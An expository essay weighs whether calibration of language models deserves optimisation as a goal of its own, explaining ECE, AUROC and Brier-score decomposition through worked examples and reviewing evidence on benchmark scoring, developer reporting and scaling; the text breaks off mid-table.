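# Whether Calibration of Language Models Is Worth Optimising in Its Own Right

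## What calibration is and how it differs from accuracy

Calibration is a property of probability forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if events it rates at 80% happen 80% of the time, events it rates at 30% happen 30% of the time, and so on for every probability it uses. Much of the theory comes from meteorology, where forecasters issue a probability of rain every day and soon find out whether it rained. For a language model, the forecast is about whether its own answer to a question is correct. The probability attached to that answer, a number between 0 and 1, is the model's confidence. The model is calibrated over a set of questions if, at each confidence level, the observed frequency of correct answers matches its confidence.

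Accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right, regardless of its confidence. A model can do well on either accuracy or calibration and poorly on the other. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that a model that assigns 0.7 confidence to every answer and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, though it still gets three answers in ten wrong. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared two image classifiers, a 5-layer network with an old design and a 110-layer network with a newer one. The newer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the old network's confidence matched its accuracy closely. A developer therefore has to decide whether to measure and train calibration in its own right, or whether it matters only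 as far as some further use depends on it. That decision depends partly on what the usual measures of calibration capture and what they miss.

### Where a language model's confidence comes from

A weather forecaster announces a probability. A language model's answer usually comes without one, and researchers have to get it from somewhere.

The most direct source is the model's token probabilities. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and multiplying these along the answer gives the probability of the whole answer. For an answer made of three tokens, $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, the product is

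$$P(w_1 \mid \text{question}) \times P(w_2 \mid \text{question}, w_1) \times P(w_3 \mid \text{question}, w_1, w_2).$$

Multiplying token probabilities gives longer answers smaller products, so researchers often take the $n$-th root, where $n$ is the number of tokens. For multiple-choice questions, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2021), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, instead divided the probability of the chosen answer by the total over all the listed answers. The resulting confidence can be badly wrong. On a question about which process produces oxygen and sugar, the language model T5 gave respiration a probability of 1.00 and photosynthesis, the correct answer, 0.00.

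Researchers can also estimate a model's confidence by asking it the same question several times, with some randomness in the generation, and taking the share of samples that give the same answer. Samples can word the same answer differently, so in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) first group them by meaning, counting "Shylock" and "Shylock in Merchant of Venice" as one answer.

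One can also prompt the model to state its confidence as a number or in words. This verbalised confidence needs no access to the model's internals and works on almost any task, but it depends heavily on how one asks for it. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tried three formats on five small models of the Qwen2.5 family: a whole number from 0 to 100, a choice among five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing, with a penalty for wrong answers. If the formats measured one stable quantity, they would rank the questions in a similar order. The rank correlations between them ran from −0.07 to 0.25, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Most of the whole numbers were also of little use, because 13,121 of the 15,000 were 90 or higher.

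Finally, researchers can train a separate predictor of whether an answer is correct, often a linear classifier on the model's internal activations. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), drawing on earlier experiments by Cacioli, reports that such classifiers separated right from wrong answers moderately well on questions where verbalised confidence did barely better than chance.

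Each confidence signal has many variants. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) tests 27 methods, of which ten use token probabilities, 13 use agreement among samples and four use verbalised confidence. A model can be well calibrated by one signal and badly by another, so saying that a model "is calibrated" is incomplete without saying which signal was used.

### Four models with the same accuracy

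Suppose that four models each answer the same 100 questions, and that each gets 80 right.

- Model A attaches a confidence of 0.80 to every answer.
- Model B attaches 0.98 to 50 answers, of which 49 are right, and 0.62 to the other 50, of which 31 are right.
- Model C attaches 0.99 to every answer.
- Model D separates the same two groups of questions as B, but attaches 0.99 to the group with 49 right answers and 0.95 to the group with 31.

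A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would show a four-way tie. To see the differences, write $c$ for the confidence attached to an answer and $y$ for the outcome, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

$$P(y = 1 \mid c = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Model A meets this condition because it gives every answer a value of 0.80, and 80% of its answers are right. Model B also meets it, because 49 of the 50 answers it gives 0.98 are right, as are 31 of the 50 it gives 0.62. Models C and D are overconfident.

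### Reliability diagrams, bins and ECE

Real models rarely use only one or two confidence values. A value such as 0.973 may occur only once in a test, and one right or wrong answer is not enough to estimate how often answers with that confidence are correct. The usual solution is binning, which groups answers into ranges of confidence and compares the average confidence in each range with the accuracy there.

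A reliability diagram plots these pairs, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Model A gives a single point on the diagonal, B gives two points on it, and C gives one point far below it, at confidence 0.99 and accuracy 0.80. D should give two points, one almost on the diagonal and one far below. But if each bin is a tenth wide, both of D's confidence values fall between 0.9 and 1, and the diagram shows one point at confidence 0.97 and accuracy 0.80. D then looks almost exactly like C, and the diagram no longer shows that D separates two quite different groups of questions.

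The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $N$ the number of all answers, and acc and conf the accuracy and average confidence within the bin. A and B score 0. C scores $|0.80 - 0.99| = 0.19$. D scores $\tfrac12 \cdot 0.01 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0.33 = 0.17$, and it gets the same 0.17 when both its groups share a bin, because both gaps point the same way.

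Bins that are too wide can hide miscalibration, because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel within a bin. Suppose model B's two confidence values were swapped, so that it assigned 0.62 to the group with 49 right answers and 0.98 to the group with 31. With a single bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.80, so the ECE is 0. With a separate bin for each group, the ECE is 0.36.

Bins that are too narrow cause a different problem, which is that they inflate ECE. Suppose model A's true chance of being right is 80% on questions of this kind. On a fresh set of 100 it would get 80 right, give or take about four, and the gap between confidence and accuracy would average about 0.03. Because ECE takes absolute values, these chance gaps never cancel, and they grow as the answers are spread more thinly over bins. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error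 Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated classifier a million times, with 200 examples each time and the usual 15 equal-width bins. ECE was systematically and substantially above zero. They found that this bias is worst for the best-calibrated models, and that bins holding equal numbers of examples reduce it. Nguyen and O'Connor (2015), in *Posterior calibration and exploratory analysis for natural language processing models*, had already recommended such bins for language tasks, where confidences cluster near 0 and 1 and leave the middle equal-width bins almost empty. So a difference of a point or two of ECE between two models, measured on a few hundred questions, is weak evidence that one is better calibrated than the other.

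ECE also depends on accuracy. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* that if a model attaches the same confidence $q$ to every answer and has accuracy $a$, its ECE is $|a - q|$. Suppose model C's developers taught it enough new facts to get 90 answers right, and it still attached 0.99 to all of them. Its ECE would fall from 0.19 to 0.09. It would be better calibrated by the definition, since calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy and a change in either can improve it. But its way of assigning confidence would be just as crude. In Yang and colleagues' comparisons, the larger one model's lead in accuracy, the larger its apparent lead in calibration tended to be (a correlation of −0.67 between accuracy gap and ECE gap). When they held accuracy equal, for instance by keeping only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong,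 many of the calibration leads shrank and the ranking often reversed.

### Discrimination and AUROC

Model A has a perfect ECE, but it gives the same confidence, 0.80, to its 80 right answers and its 20 wrong ones, so nobody could use its confidence to decide which answers to check. It lacks discrimination, the capacity of confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones, whatever the actual confidence values are.

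The standard measure of discrimination is the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name comes from a plot, but the quantity has a simpler meaning, which *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains as a bet. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one has the higher confidence. The AUROC is how often the bet wins, with ties counting half:

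$$\text{AUROC} = P(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac12 P(c^{+} = c^{-}),$$

where $c^{+}$ is the confidence of the right answer and $c^{-}$ that of the wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 means that every right answer outranks every wrong one.

For models A and C every draw is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. For model B there are 80 × 20 = 1,600 pairs. In 49 × 19 = 931 of them the right answer comes from the 0.98 group and the wrong one from the 0.62 group, so the bet wins. In 638 pairs both answers come from the same group and tie, and in the remaining 31 the bet loses. Counting each tie as half a win, the AUROC is (931 + 319) / 1,600, or about 0.78. Model D has the same AUROC because only the order of the confidences matters, and 0.99 is above 0.95 just as 0.98 is above 0.62.

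AUROC ignores the actual confidence values, which is sometimes what a researcher wants. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses it because verbalised confidence is often on the wrong scale and agreement among a handful of samples can take only a handful of values, yet both may still rank answers usefully. But AUROC cannot detect D's miscalibration. D's confidence of 0.95 implies two or three mistakes in 50 answers, and D makes 19. Lamb and colleagues stress that neither good calibration nor good ranking implies the other, so a report that measures only one does not establish the other.

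### The Brier score and proper scoring rules

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, responds to both. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2.$$

Each of model A's right answers scores $(0.80 - 1)^2 = 0.04$ and each wrong one scores $0.80^2 = 0.64$, which averages to 0.160. Model B scores 0.128, C scores 0.196 and D scores 0.182.

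Squaring the difference may look like an arbitrary choice, but it has a particular virtue. Suppose the true chance that an answer is right is $t$, and the model attaches $c$. The expected penalty is

$$t(1-c)^2 + (1-t)c^2 = (c-t)^2 + t(1-t).$$

The second term does not depend on $c$, and the first is smallest when $c = t$, so the best report is the true probability. A score with this property is a proper scoring rule, and it is strictly proper if no other report does equally well. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat the property as essential for evaluating forecasts, because without it a forecaster can improve its score by misreporting. For example, suppose the score is the absolute difference $|c - y|$ and the true probability is 0.8. Reporting 0.8 gives an average penalty of 0.32, while reporting 1 gives only 0.20, so training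 on this score would push a model towards false certainty. The logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also strictly proper.

ECE is not a proper scoring rule. A model can achieve an ECE of zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, as A does, even when it could have distinguished easy questions from hard ones.

### Splitting the Brier score

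The two things the Brier score responds to can be pulled apart exactly. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, proved that any strictly proper score splits into a part for calibration and a part for what they call refinement. Nguyen and O'Connor, who use the split in measuring the calibration of language-processing software, write it for the Brier score. With $a_c$ for the accuracy among answers that carry confidence $c$, it reads

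$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(c - a_c)^2\bigr]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[a_c(1 - a_c)\bigr]}_{\text{refinement}},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all answers. It is the expected penalty from before, taken group by group. The calibration term squares the gaps where ECE takes their absolute size, so it weighs large gaps more heavily. The refinement term is small when each group consists almost entirely of right answers or almost entirely of wrong ones, and lower is better for both terms.

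| Model | Confidence (right answers) | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Calibration term | Refinement term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 on 100 (80) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.160 | 0 | 0.160 |
| B | 0.98 on 50 (49); 0.62 on 50 (31) | 0 | 0.78 | 0.128 | 0 | 0.128 |
| C | 0.99 on 100 (80) | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.196 | 0.036 | 0.160 |
| D | 0.99 on 50 (49); 0.95 on 50 (31) | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.182 | 0.054 | 0.128 |

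Model D has a worse Brier score than A and a much worse ECE, but it carries more information. DeGroot and Fienberg define one forecaster as at least as informative as another if the second's forecasts can be produced from the first's, possibly using a random device, without looking at the outcomes. Replacing every number in D's output with 0.80 produces A's output. D's output can't be produced from A's, because A's output doesn't show which group a question belongs to. DeGroot and Fienberg make the same complaint about a weather forecaster who is perfectly calibrated because he announces the long-run frequency of rain every day, but is useless to anyone who already knows the climate.

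Others can also repair the fault in D. Someone with a record of D's past answers could see that those labelled 0.99 were correct 98% of the time and those labelled 0.95 were correct 62% of the time, and relabel accordingly. This is recalibration, which adjusts a trained model's confidence using a function fitted on labelled examples and leaves its answers unchanged. It turns D into B. It also turns C into A, but cannot improve C any further. The reason, shown in *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026), is that the refinement term is the lowest score that any relabelling of the existing groups can reach, and replacing each label with the group's observed accuracy reaches it under every proper scoring rule. Recalibration assumes that future questions resemble the recorded ones.

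A second way to repair D is to relabel both of its groups 0.80. This also brings the ECE to 0, and it removes the distinction D made between the groups. The two repairs are equally good by ECE, but the first has a better Brier score (0.128 against 0.160) and a better AUROC.

Something similar happens with real models. Ghosh and colleagues compared verbalised confidence with agreement among ten samples on 842 questions, of which the models got about 28% right. Verbalised confidence had the lower ECE (0.037 against 0.070), largely because it stayed near the overall accuracy, as A does. But its resolution, the amount by which a signal's refinement term improves on that of a constant forecast, was only 0.032, half the 0.064 of sampling agreement. Sampling agreement therefore had the better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171. Like D, it was informative but somewhat miscalibrated. Its calibration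 term was only 0.008, far too small to cancel its advantage in resolution, whereas D loses to A because its numbers are much further off.

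## The case for treating calibration as a goal of its own

People who call on developers to take calibration seriously can mean different things. The mildest request is that developers measure calibration and report it alongside accuracy whenever they test a model. A stronger request is that they fail any model whose confidence is too far from its accuracy, however many questions it gets right. The strongest is that they include calibration in the training objective.

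These requests need different amounts of support. Measuring calibration takes little effort, and a developer has enough reason to do it if accuracy figures don't show how well calibrated the model is and somebody wants to know. Making calibration a condition also requires agreement on a threshold, the questions and the confidence signal. The condition would also have to guard against models like A, which attaches 0.80 to every answer and so passes any test based on ECE. Training for calibration requires evidence that the gain outweighs the drawbacks and that the developer could not get the same gain by recalibrating the finished model.

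The argument for treating calibration as a goal of its own rests on four premises: a model's accuracy does not determine its calibration; scoring models by accuracy alone rewards guessing; greater capability alone does not make models calibrated; and developers cannot foresee every use of a model, so a property that serves many uses is worth supplying in advance. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the fullest current statement of the case in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*. They want calibration to become "a primary evaluation and optimization target", which means both measuring it and training for it.

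### Equal accuracy, different calibration

The two image classifiers that Guo and colleagues compared differed in both accuracy and calibration. Nguyen and O'Connor made a more controlled comparison, using pairs of older language-processing models that performed about equally well.

Choosing a classifier by its F1 score can mean choosing the one with worse calibration. In one experiment, two classifiers predicted from the words of a tweet whether its author had included a smiley, which the researchers had deleted. Naive Bayes treats every word as independent evidence, so it counts two words that usually occur together twice, while logistic regression weighs the words jointly. The researchers trained both on 100,000 tweets from early 2014 and tested them on another 100,000 from early 2015. Naive Bayes did slightly better on F1, which combines the share of predicted smileys that were real with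 the share of real smileys found (73.8% against 72.9%). But its calibration error, measured as the square root of the Brier score's calibration term, was 0.105, more than twice the 0.041 for logistic regression.

The other experiment compared two taggers (programs that label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on), a hidden Markov model and a conditional random field. Nguyen and O'Connor trained the conditional random field on only 3,000 of the 11,772 training sentences, which lowered its accuracy to the hidden Markov model's level of about 88.7%. The hidden Markov model was very underconfident and the conditional random field was overconfident. Someone who knew only the accuracy could not have told whether to adjust a tagger's probabilities up or down.

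Nguyen and O'Connor had a practical reason to care about calibration. Some software passes several candidate analyses of a sentence to the next stage, weighted by probability, so that a later step can correct an earlier mistake. If the first stage is overconfident, its top candidate gets so much weight that the others do little good. A developer who checks only the top candidates or the final output will have trouble finding the fault.

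These models are small and old, but the premise is a logical one, so a single counterexample is enough to establish it. The premise supports measuring calibration, but it doesn't yet give a reason to think that bad calibration does much harm or that developers should train against it.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

On most tests a model scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that declining to answer is never the best policy under this scoring, because even a wild guess might be right. They examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only WildBench gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even under WildBench's grading guide, "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer containing factual errors.

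The effect on comparisons between models can be large. Kalai and colleagues asked two OpenAI models the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA, first without further instruction and then with a note that only correct answers would earn credit, so the model should guess if unsure.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question alone | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
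| o4-mini, question alone | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini on the plain questions, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. Its lead came entirely from guessing more often, and GPT-5-mini was ahead once both models guessed.

The obvious repair is to subtract points for wrong answers, as some school exams do. Kalai and colleagues add that the test should announce the penalty in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $L$ points. A model whose chance of being right is $p$ can expect

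$$p - (1-p)L$$

from answering. This is above zero exactly when

$$p > t = \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

With no penalty, the threshold $t$ is 0 and the model should always answer. Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 give thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. If the examiner doesn't announce the penalty, a model has no basis for choosing a threshold, and a cautious model may score lower than a reckless one merely because the examiner had a low penalty in mind.

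The four models from the previous section show what such a test detects. Each gets 80 of its 100 answers right. If each answers only when its confidence exceeds the threshold, their total scores are as follows.

| Model | $L=0$ | $L=1$ | $L=3$ | $L=9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.80 on everything) | 80 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| B (0.98 or 0.62, both accurate) | 80 | 60 | 46 | 40 |
| C (0.99 on everything) | 80 | 60 | 20 | −100 |
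| D (0.99 or 0.95, the latter far too high) | 80 | 60 | 20 | −100 |

At low penalties all four models score equally well, and calibration makes no difference. At $L=9$ the overconfident models C and D answer everything and score far below zero, while A always abstains and scores zero. B scores above zero because it is calibrated and its confidence separates good answers from bad ones. An open-rubric score therefore rewards calibration and discrimination together, and only when they change whether a model answers.

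In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tried the scheme on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 to see whether each way of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple safeguard. With the safeguard, the model answers twice and abstains if it judges that its two answers disagree. Under plain accuracy scoring, the safeguard lowered all four models' scores; Gemini 3 Pro fell from 0.71 to 0.61. With an announced penalty of 1, it raised all four scores, and Gemini 3 Pro rose from 0.46 to 0.55. The safeguard also raised scores at the higher penalties and at a penalty of 0, though for the latter the researchers had changed it so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

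The scores without the safeguard are more direct evidence about calibration. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so answering "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than three quarters of a model's answers were right, although the model had been instructed to answer only when it was more than 75% likely to be right. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence, which is the natural reading. However, the test records whether a model answers, not how confident it is, so a model with reasonable confidence that failed to apply the rule would get the same score.

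This evidence is a good case against reporting accuracy as the only headline figure. Developers choose data, architectures and training methods partly by benchmark scores, so a score that rewards guessing will tend to produce models that guess. Kalai and colleagues admit that users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a question, and that the scheme has no place for a hedged answer such as "I would guess 1974".

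They also differ on the remedy from Hu and colleagues, who want every benchmark to report a calibration metric such as ECE or the Brier score alongside accuracy. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which announced an earlier version of Kalai and colleagues' work, argues that adding a few uncertainty-aware tests will not help while the main scoreboards keep rewarding lucky guesses. If that is right, measuring calibration without changing how people rank models may achieve little.

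### What developers report now

Hu and colleagues say that developers have gone backwards on measuring calibration. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 included calibration curves, but Hu and colleagues found no calibration metric in 29 later model cards and technical reports from ten developers, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6. Some of these documents gave results on SimpleQA, but only for factual accuracy. Hu and colleagues conclude that no major release since GPT-4 has explicitly evaluated calibration.

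That conclusion is too sweeping for 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, has separate sections on factual hallucinations and on overconfidence. According to its summary, testers found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. So at least one leading developer looks for the problem and publishes unfavourable findings. But the summary gives no calibration figure. Its finding is about whether the model sounded surer than it was, whereas calibration is about how often answers given at a certain level of confidence are right. A reader could not use the summary to work out how much to trust an answer given with 90% confidence.

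Calibration figures are easy to find outside the developers' own documents. On Scale Labs' leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard academic questions, each model must give an answer and a confidence. For 53 of the 55 entries, the leaderboard lists a calibration error in percentage points, computed with squared gaps like Nguyen and O'Connor's. Hu and colleagues mention this leaderboard as a step in the right direction. It also supports OpenAI's worry about side metrics, because Scale Labs calls calibration error important but still ranks the models by accuracy.

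The accuracy ranking doesn't show how much models differ in calibration. The models in second and third place have accuracies of 46.5% and 46.4%, but calibration errors of 20 and 51. Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam* identifies the third as Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. A model with the same accuracy that claimed to be 100% certain of every answer would have an error of about 54, so Gemini's stated confidence was barely more useful than claiming certainty every time.

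The absolute level of these errors may be misleading. The organisers accepted a question only if several leading models of the time answered it incorrectly (or, if it was multiple choice, did no better than chance). Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions at 80% confidence and gets 200 wrong. A test made up of just those 200 would show 80% confidence and zero accuracy. Newer models had no part in the selection, but they probably share some of the older ones' weaknesses, so the benchmark is likely to make them look more overconfident than they are on ordinary questions. Mistakes in the answer key also make models look more overconfident. Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that the research organisation FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect, and the organisers have since been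 revising the set. Both problems have less effect on comparisons between models on the same questions.

Kalai and colleagues object to calibration error as a metric. A model that attaches 0% confidence to every answer has a calibration error of zero if all its answers are wrong and 100% if they are all right. Both cases are extreme, but they show that a model with a low calibration error can still make many false statements. Hu and colleagues would agree, since they ask for calibration figures in addition to accuracy.

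### Whether more capable models calibrate themselves

If calibration improved with capability, developers could work on capability alone. Hu and colleagues consider this objection and reject it. The strongest evidence for the objection comes from image recognition.

In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues measured the calibration of 180 image classifiers from 16 families. They found that several of the newest families were both more accurate and better calibrated than the older networks, although their designers had concentrated on accuracy. Earlier work by Guo and colleagues had suggested that calibration was getting worse as networks became more accurate.

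The researchers suspect that architecture made the difference. Size does not explain it, since within most families the larger models had slightly higher ECE on ordinary images, a pattern that showed clearly after a simple recalibration had removed general over- or underconfidence. On blurred or otherwise corrupted images this mostly reversed, and larger models were better calibrated. Extra training data does not explain the difference either. The researchers compared versions of one network design that were first trained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images, and the ECE after recalibration was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185.

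Minderer and colleagues also asked whether to prefer a more accurate model or a better calibrated one. They took two classifiers from the same family, one with an error rate lower by 0.08 and the other with an ECE lower by 0.009, and let each abstain on the cases where it was least confident. They penalised both abstentions and mistakes, weighting mistakes up to 100 times as heavily. For abstention rates up to 70%, the more accurate model had the lower total penalty at every weighting they tried. This is weak evidence against treating calibration as a separate goal, because the difference in ECE was tiny, while the calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam differ by tens of points. The comparison also fixes the share of cases on which a model abstains, so the choice of cases depends on how confidence ranks them, and the test mostly doesn't measure calibration.

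Against the hope that progress will take care of calibration, Hu and colleagues cite Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*. This work deals mainly with base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training as assistants, at sizes from about 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. It compares two averages. One is the model's surprise at text it generates itself (its entropy), and the other is its surprise at text that people wrote (its log loss), where surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text. A model is entropy calibrated if the two are equal:

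$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \hat p}\bigl[-\log \hat p(y)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p^*}\bigl[-\log \hat p(y)\bigr],$$

where $\hat p$ is the model's distribution over texts and $p^*$ the human one. In practice the two start close together and then drift apart. The model takes its own slightly odd output as the input for the next step, and the text becomes steadily less predictable.

Cao and colleagues found that this error shrinks as a power of model size, with an exponent of around −0.05 for encyclopedia articles and stories and around −0.3 for computer code. Reducing the error tenfold takes $10^{10}$ times as much data with an exponent of −0.10, but only about a thousand times as much with −0.33.

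They explain the difference with a simple model of rare words. Suppose the $r$-th most common word has a frequency proportional to $1/r^{\alpha}$, and that the text goes off the rails whenever the model produces a word it saw only once in training. After $m$ training words, the chance of producing one is proportional to

$$m^{1/\alpha - 1}.$$

For ordinary text, $\alpha$ is close to 1, so the exponent is close to 0 and more data hardly helps, because new rare words keep appearing. For code, $\alpha$ is about 1.5, which gives an exponent of −1/3.

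Hu and colleagues take this to show that larger models are no better calibrated than smaller ones. That leaves out the result for code and, more importantly, concerns a different property. We cannot infer from the predictability of a long passage from a base model whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and Cao and colleagues themselves distinguish their problem from the calibration of answers. Hu and colleagues need this distinction too. They say elsewhere that base models are often well calibrated and that developers only need to stop spoiling this in later training, which is consistent with their claim about larger models only if the two are about different kinds of calibration.

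Humanity's Last Exam offers some evidence that capability seems to help language models attach better-calibrated confidence to their answers. The 22 models with accuracy below 10% have calibration errors between 69 and 89, while the top ten have errors between 20 and 57 where Scale Labs gives one. But some of this difference is the automatic gain that model C would get from learning new facts. The relationship between accuracy and calibration is also loose. One model with an accuracy of only 20.3% has an error of 34, lower than the leader's 39. Similarly, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 was more accurate overall than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but made up facts slightly more often.

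The objection is partly right, since image classifiers did become better calibrated without anyone making that the main aim. But classifiers are trained to assign a probability to every label, using a loss that is itself a proper scoring rule, and a chat assistant's stated confidence has no such direct training. The record for language models is too uneven for a developer to rely on progress alone. The premise still holds, but for different reasons than the evidence Hu and colleagues give.

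### Supplying a property for uses nobody has planned

A company that sells access to a general-purpose model does not know what its customers will build. One may want to send doubtful answers to a human reviewer, another to show several candidate answers when the model is unsure of the first, and a third to run a web search only when the model is unsure. The right threshold differs in each case because applications differ in how much harm a mistake does, how much delay is acceptable and how much time reviewers have. Hu and colleagues propose that the provider make sure the model's confidence matches how often it is right, and that the customer decide what to do at each level of confidence. They call calibration "infrastructure", meaning that every model should have it, whether or not a particular application uses it.

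Nguyen and O'Connor argued similarly in 2015 that if a model's probabilities are meaningful, people can use them for any later purpose. Their example was political scientists who trace trends in international events through large collections of news text. The software has to identify which noun phrases refer to the same person or country, and it often gets this wrong. Nguyen and O'Connor could put an interval around each trend by sampling many possible readings, and the interval was wide where the software's output was uncertain. Nobody has labelled these texts with the right answers, so the researchers who use them cannot measure the error or recalibrate, and they depend on whoever supplied the probabilities to have calibrated them.

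The premise is most persuasive here. It is weaker for a customer with a few thousand labelled examples from the intended application, who can use them to recalibrate the model's confidence on the questions that matter. That customer needs a signal with good discrimination and can tolerate D's faulty numbers.

A second difficulty is that calibration holds only over a given set of questions. Suppose a provider accurately reports that answers given with 0.80 confidence are right 80% of the time on its own broad test. If a customer asks only about tax law, and such answers are right half the time there, the model is badly overconfident for that customer. A provider can therefore calibrate a model once for everybody only to the extent that the calibration carries over to new questions. Minderer and colleagues report partly encouraging results for image models. The models with the best combination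 of accuracy and calibration on standard images kept their lead on other image collections. But calibration error generally rose as the images became more corrupted, so a customer could rely on the ranking of the models more than on the numbers themselves.

The premise also depends on how hard calibration is to achieve, since a property that might be useful some day is worth supplying only if doing so is fairly easy. OpenAI says that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate. In its example, a small model with no knowledge of Māori can answer "I don't know" to any question in Māori. A model with a little Māori has a harder task, because it has to estimate the limits of its knowledge. Current models are more often in this second position, since they have some knowledge of almost every subject. The example therefore shows that calibration can take little computation when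 a model has no relevant knowledge, but leaves open how much it takes in other cases.

### Two further objections

Some people doubt that calibration is desirable, because many users want the single best answer and there is evidence that people like confident, direct replies. Hu and colleagues answer that this confuses having a confidence signal with showing it. A designer may hide the signal and present one plain answer, but the system needs the signal for the designer to make that decision sensibly, or to send a risky question elsewhere.

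This is a convincing answer about display, but it does not deal with the possibility that training for calibration makes the single best answer worse, which would harm a customer who wants only that answer. It also does not show that the confidence signal has to come from the model's own training. A separate predictor or agreement among samples could supply it, followed by recalibration. Hu and colleagues themselves describe combining a good confidence estimator with a calibration method as a practical way to improve calibration, and they list recalibration after training among those methods. If they are right, a developer could meet a calibration condition without training the model for it. Their reply supports making reliable confidence available much more than it supports changing the training objective.

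The remaining objection is that Hu and colleagues' case covers too much. They count four things as miscalibration: skewed choices when a user asks for a random one, too much or too little confidence in answers, too narrow a range of outputs, and a model's poor estimates of its own abilities. A critic may say that these are separate problems with separate remedies, such as document retrieval for false statements and better safety filters for needless refusals. Hu and colleagues reply that such remedies are patches. A filter has to estimate how likely a request is to be harmful, and a system that routes questions to specialised models has to predict which one can answer, so both still need calibration.

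They are right that these components need good probability estimates, but it does not follow that the four problems have a common source. Hu and colleagues say that their framework is a way to diagnose failures, that it makes no claim about a single cause, and that no one solution will fix all four. Yet a few lines later they urge developers to target the "root" instead of patching symptoms, which makes sense only if the problems share a cause. If they don't, each kind of calibration needs its own evidence that training for it is worthwhile, and improving one may not improve the others. The kinds can even conflict. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model with calibrated next-word probabilities must make some false statements, so in that case a form of calibration requires some loss of truthfulness.

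## Calibrated about what: next words, answers, ranges of opinion and one's own ability

So far, calibration has mostly meant that a model's confidence in its answers matches how often they are right. But researchers also use the term for other comparisons, such as how closely the words a model generates match the words people write. Evidence that one kind of calibration is worth optimising applies to another kind only if the two tend to rise and fall together.

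Hu and colleagues sort miscalibration into semantic, probabilistic, distributional and metacognitive types. The table uses plainer terms for these and adds calibration to text, which pretraining produces.

| Kind of calibration | What should match | The target |
|---|---|---|
| To text | Probabilities of next words, and so of whole passages | How often people write them |
| About answers (semantic) | Confidence in an answer | How often such answers are correct |
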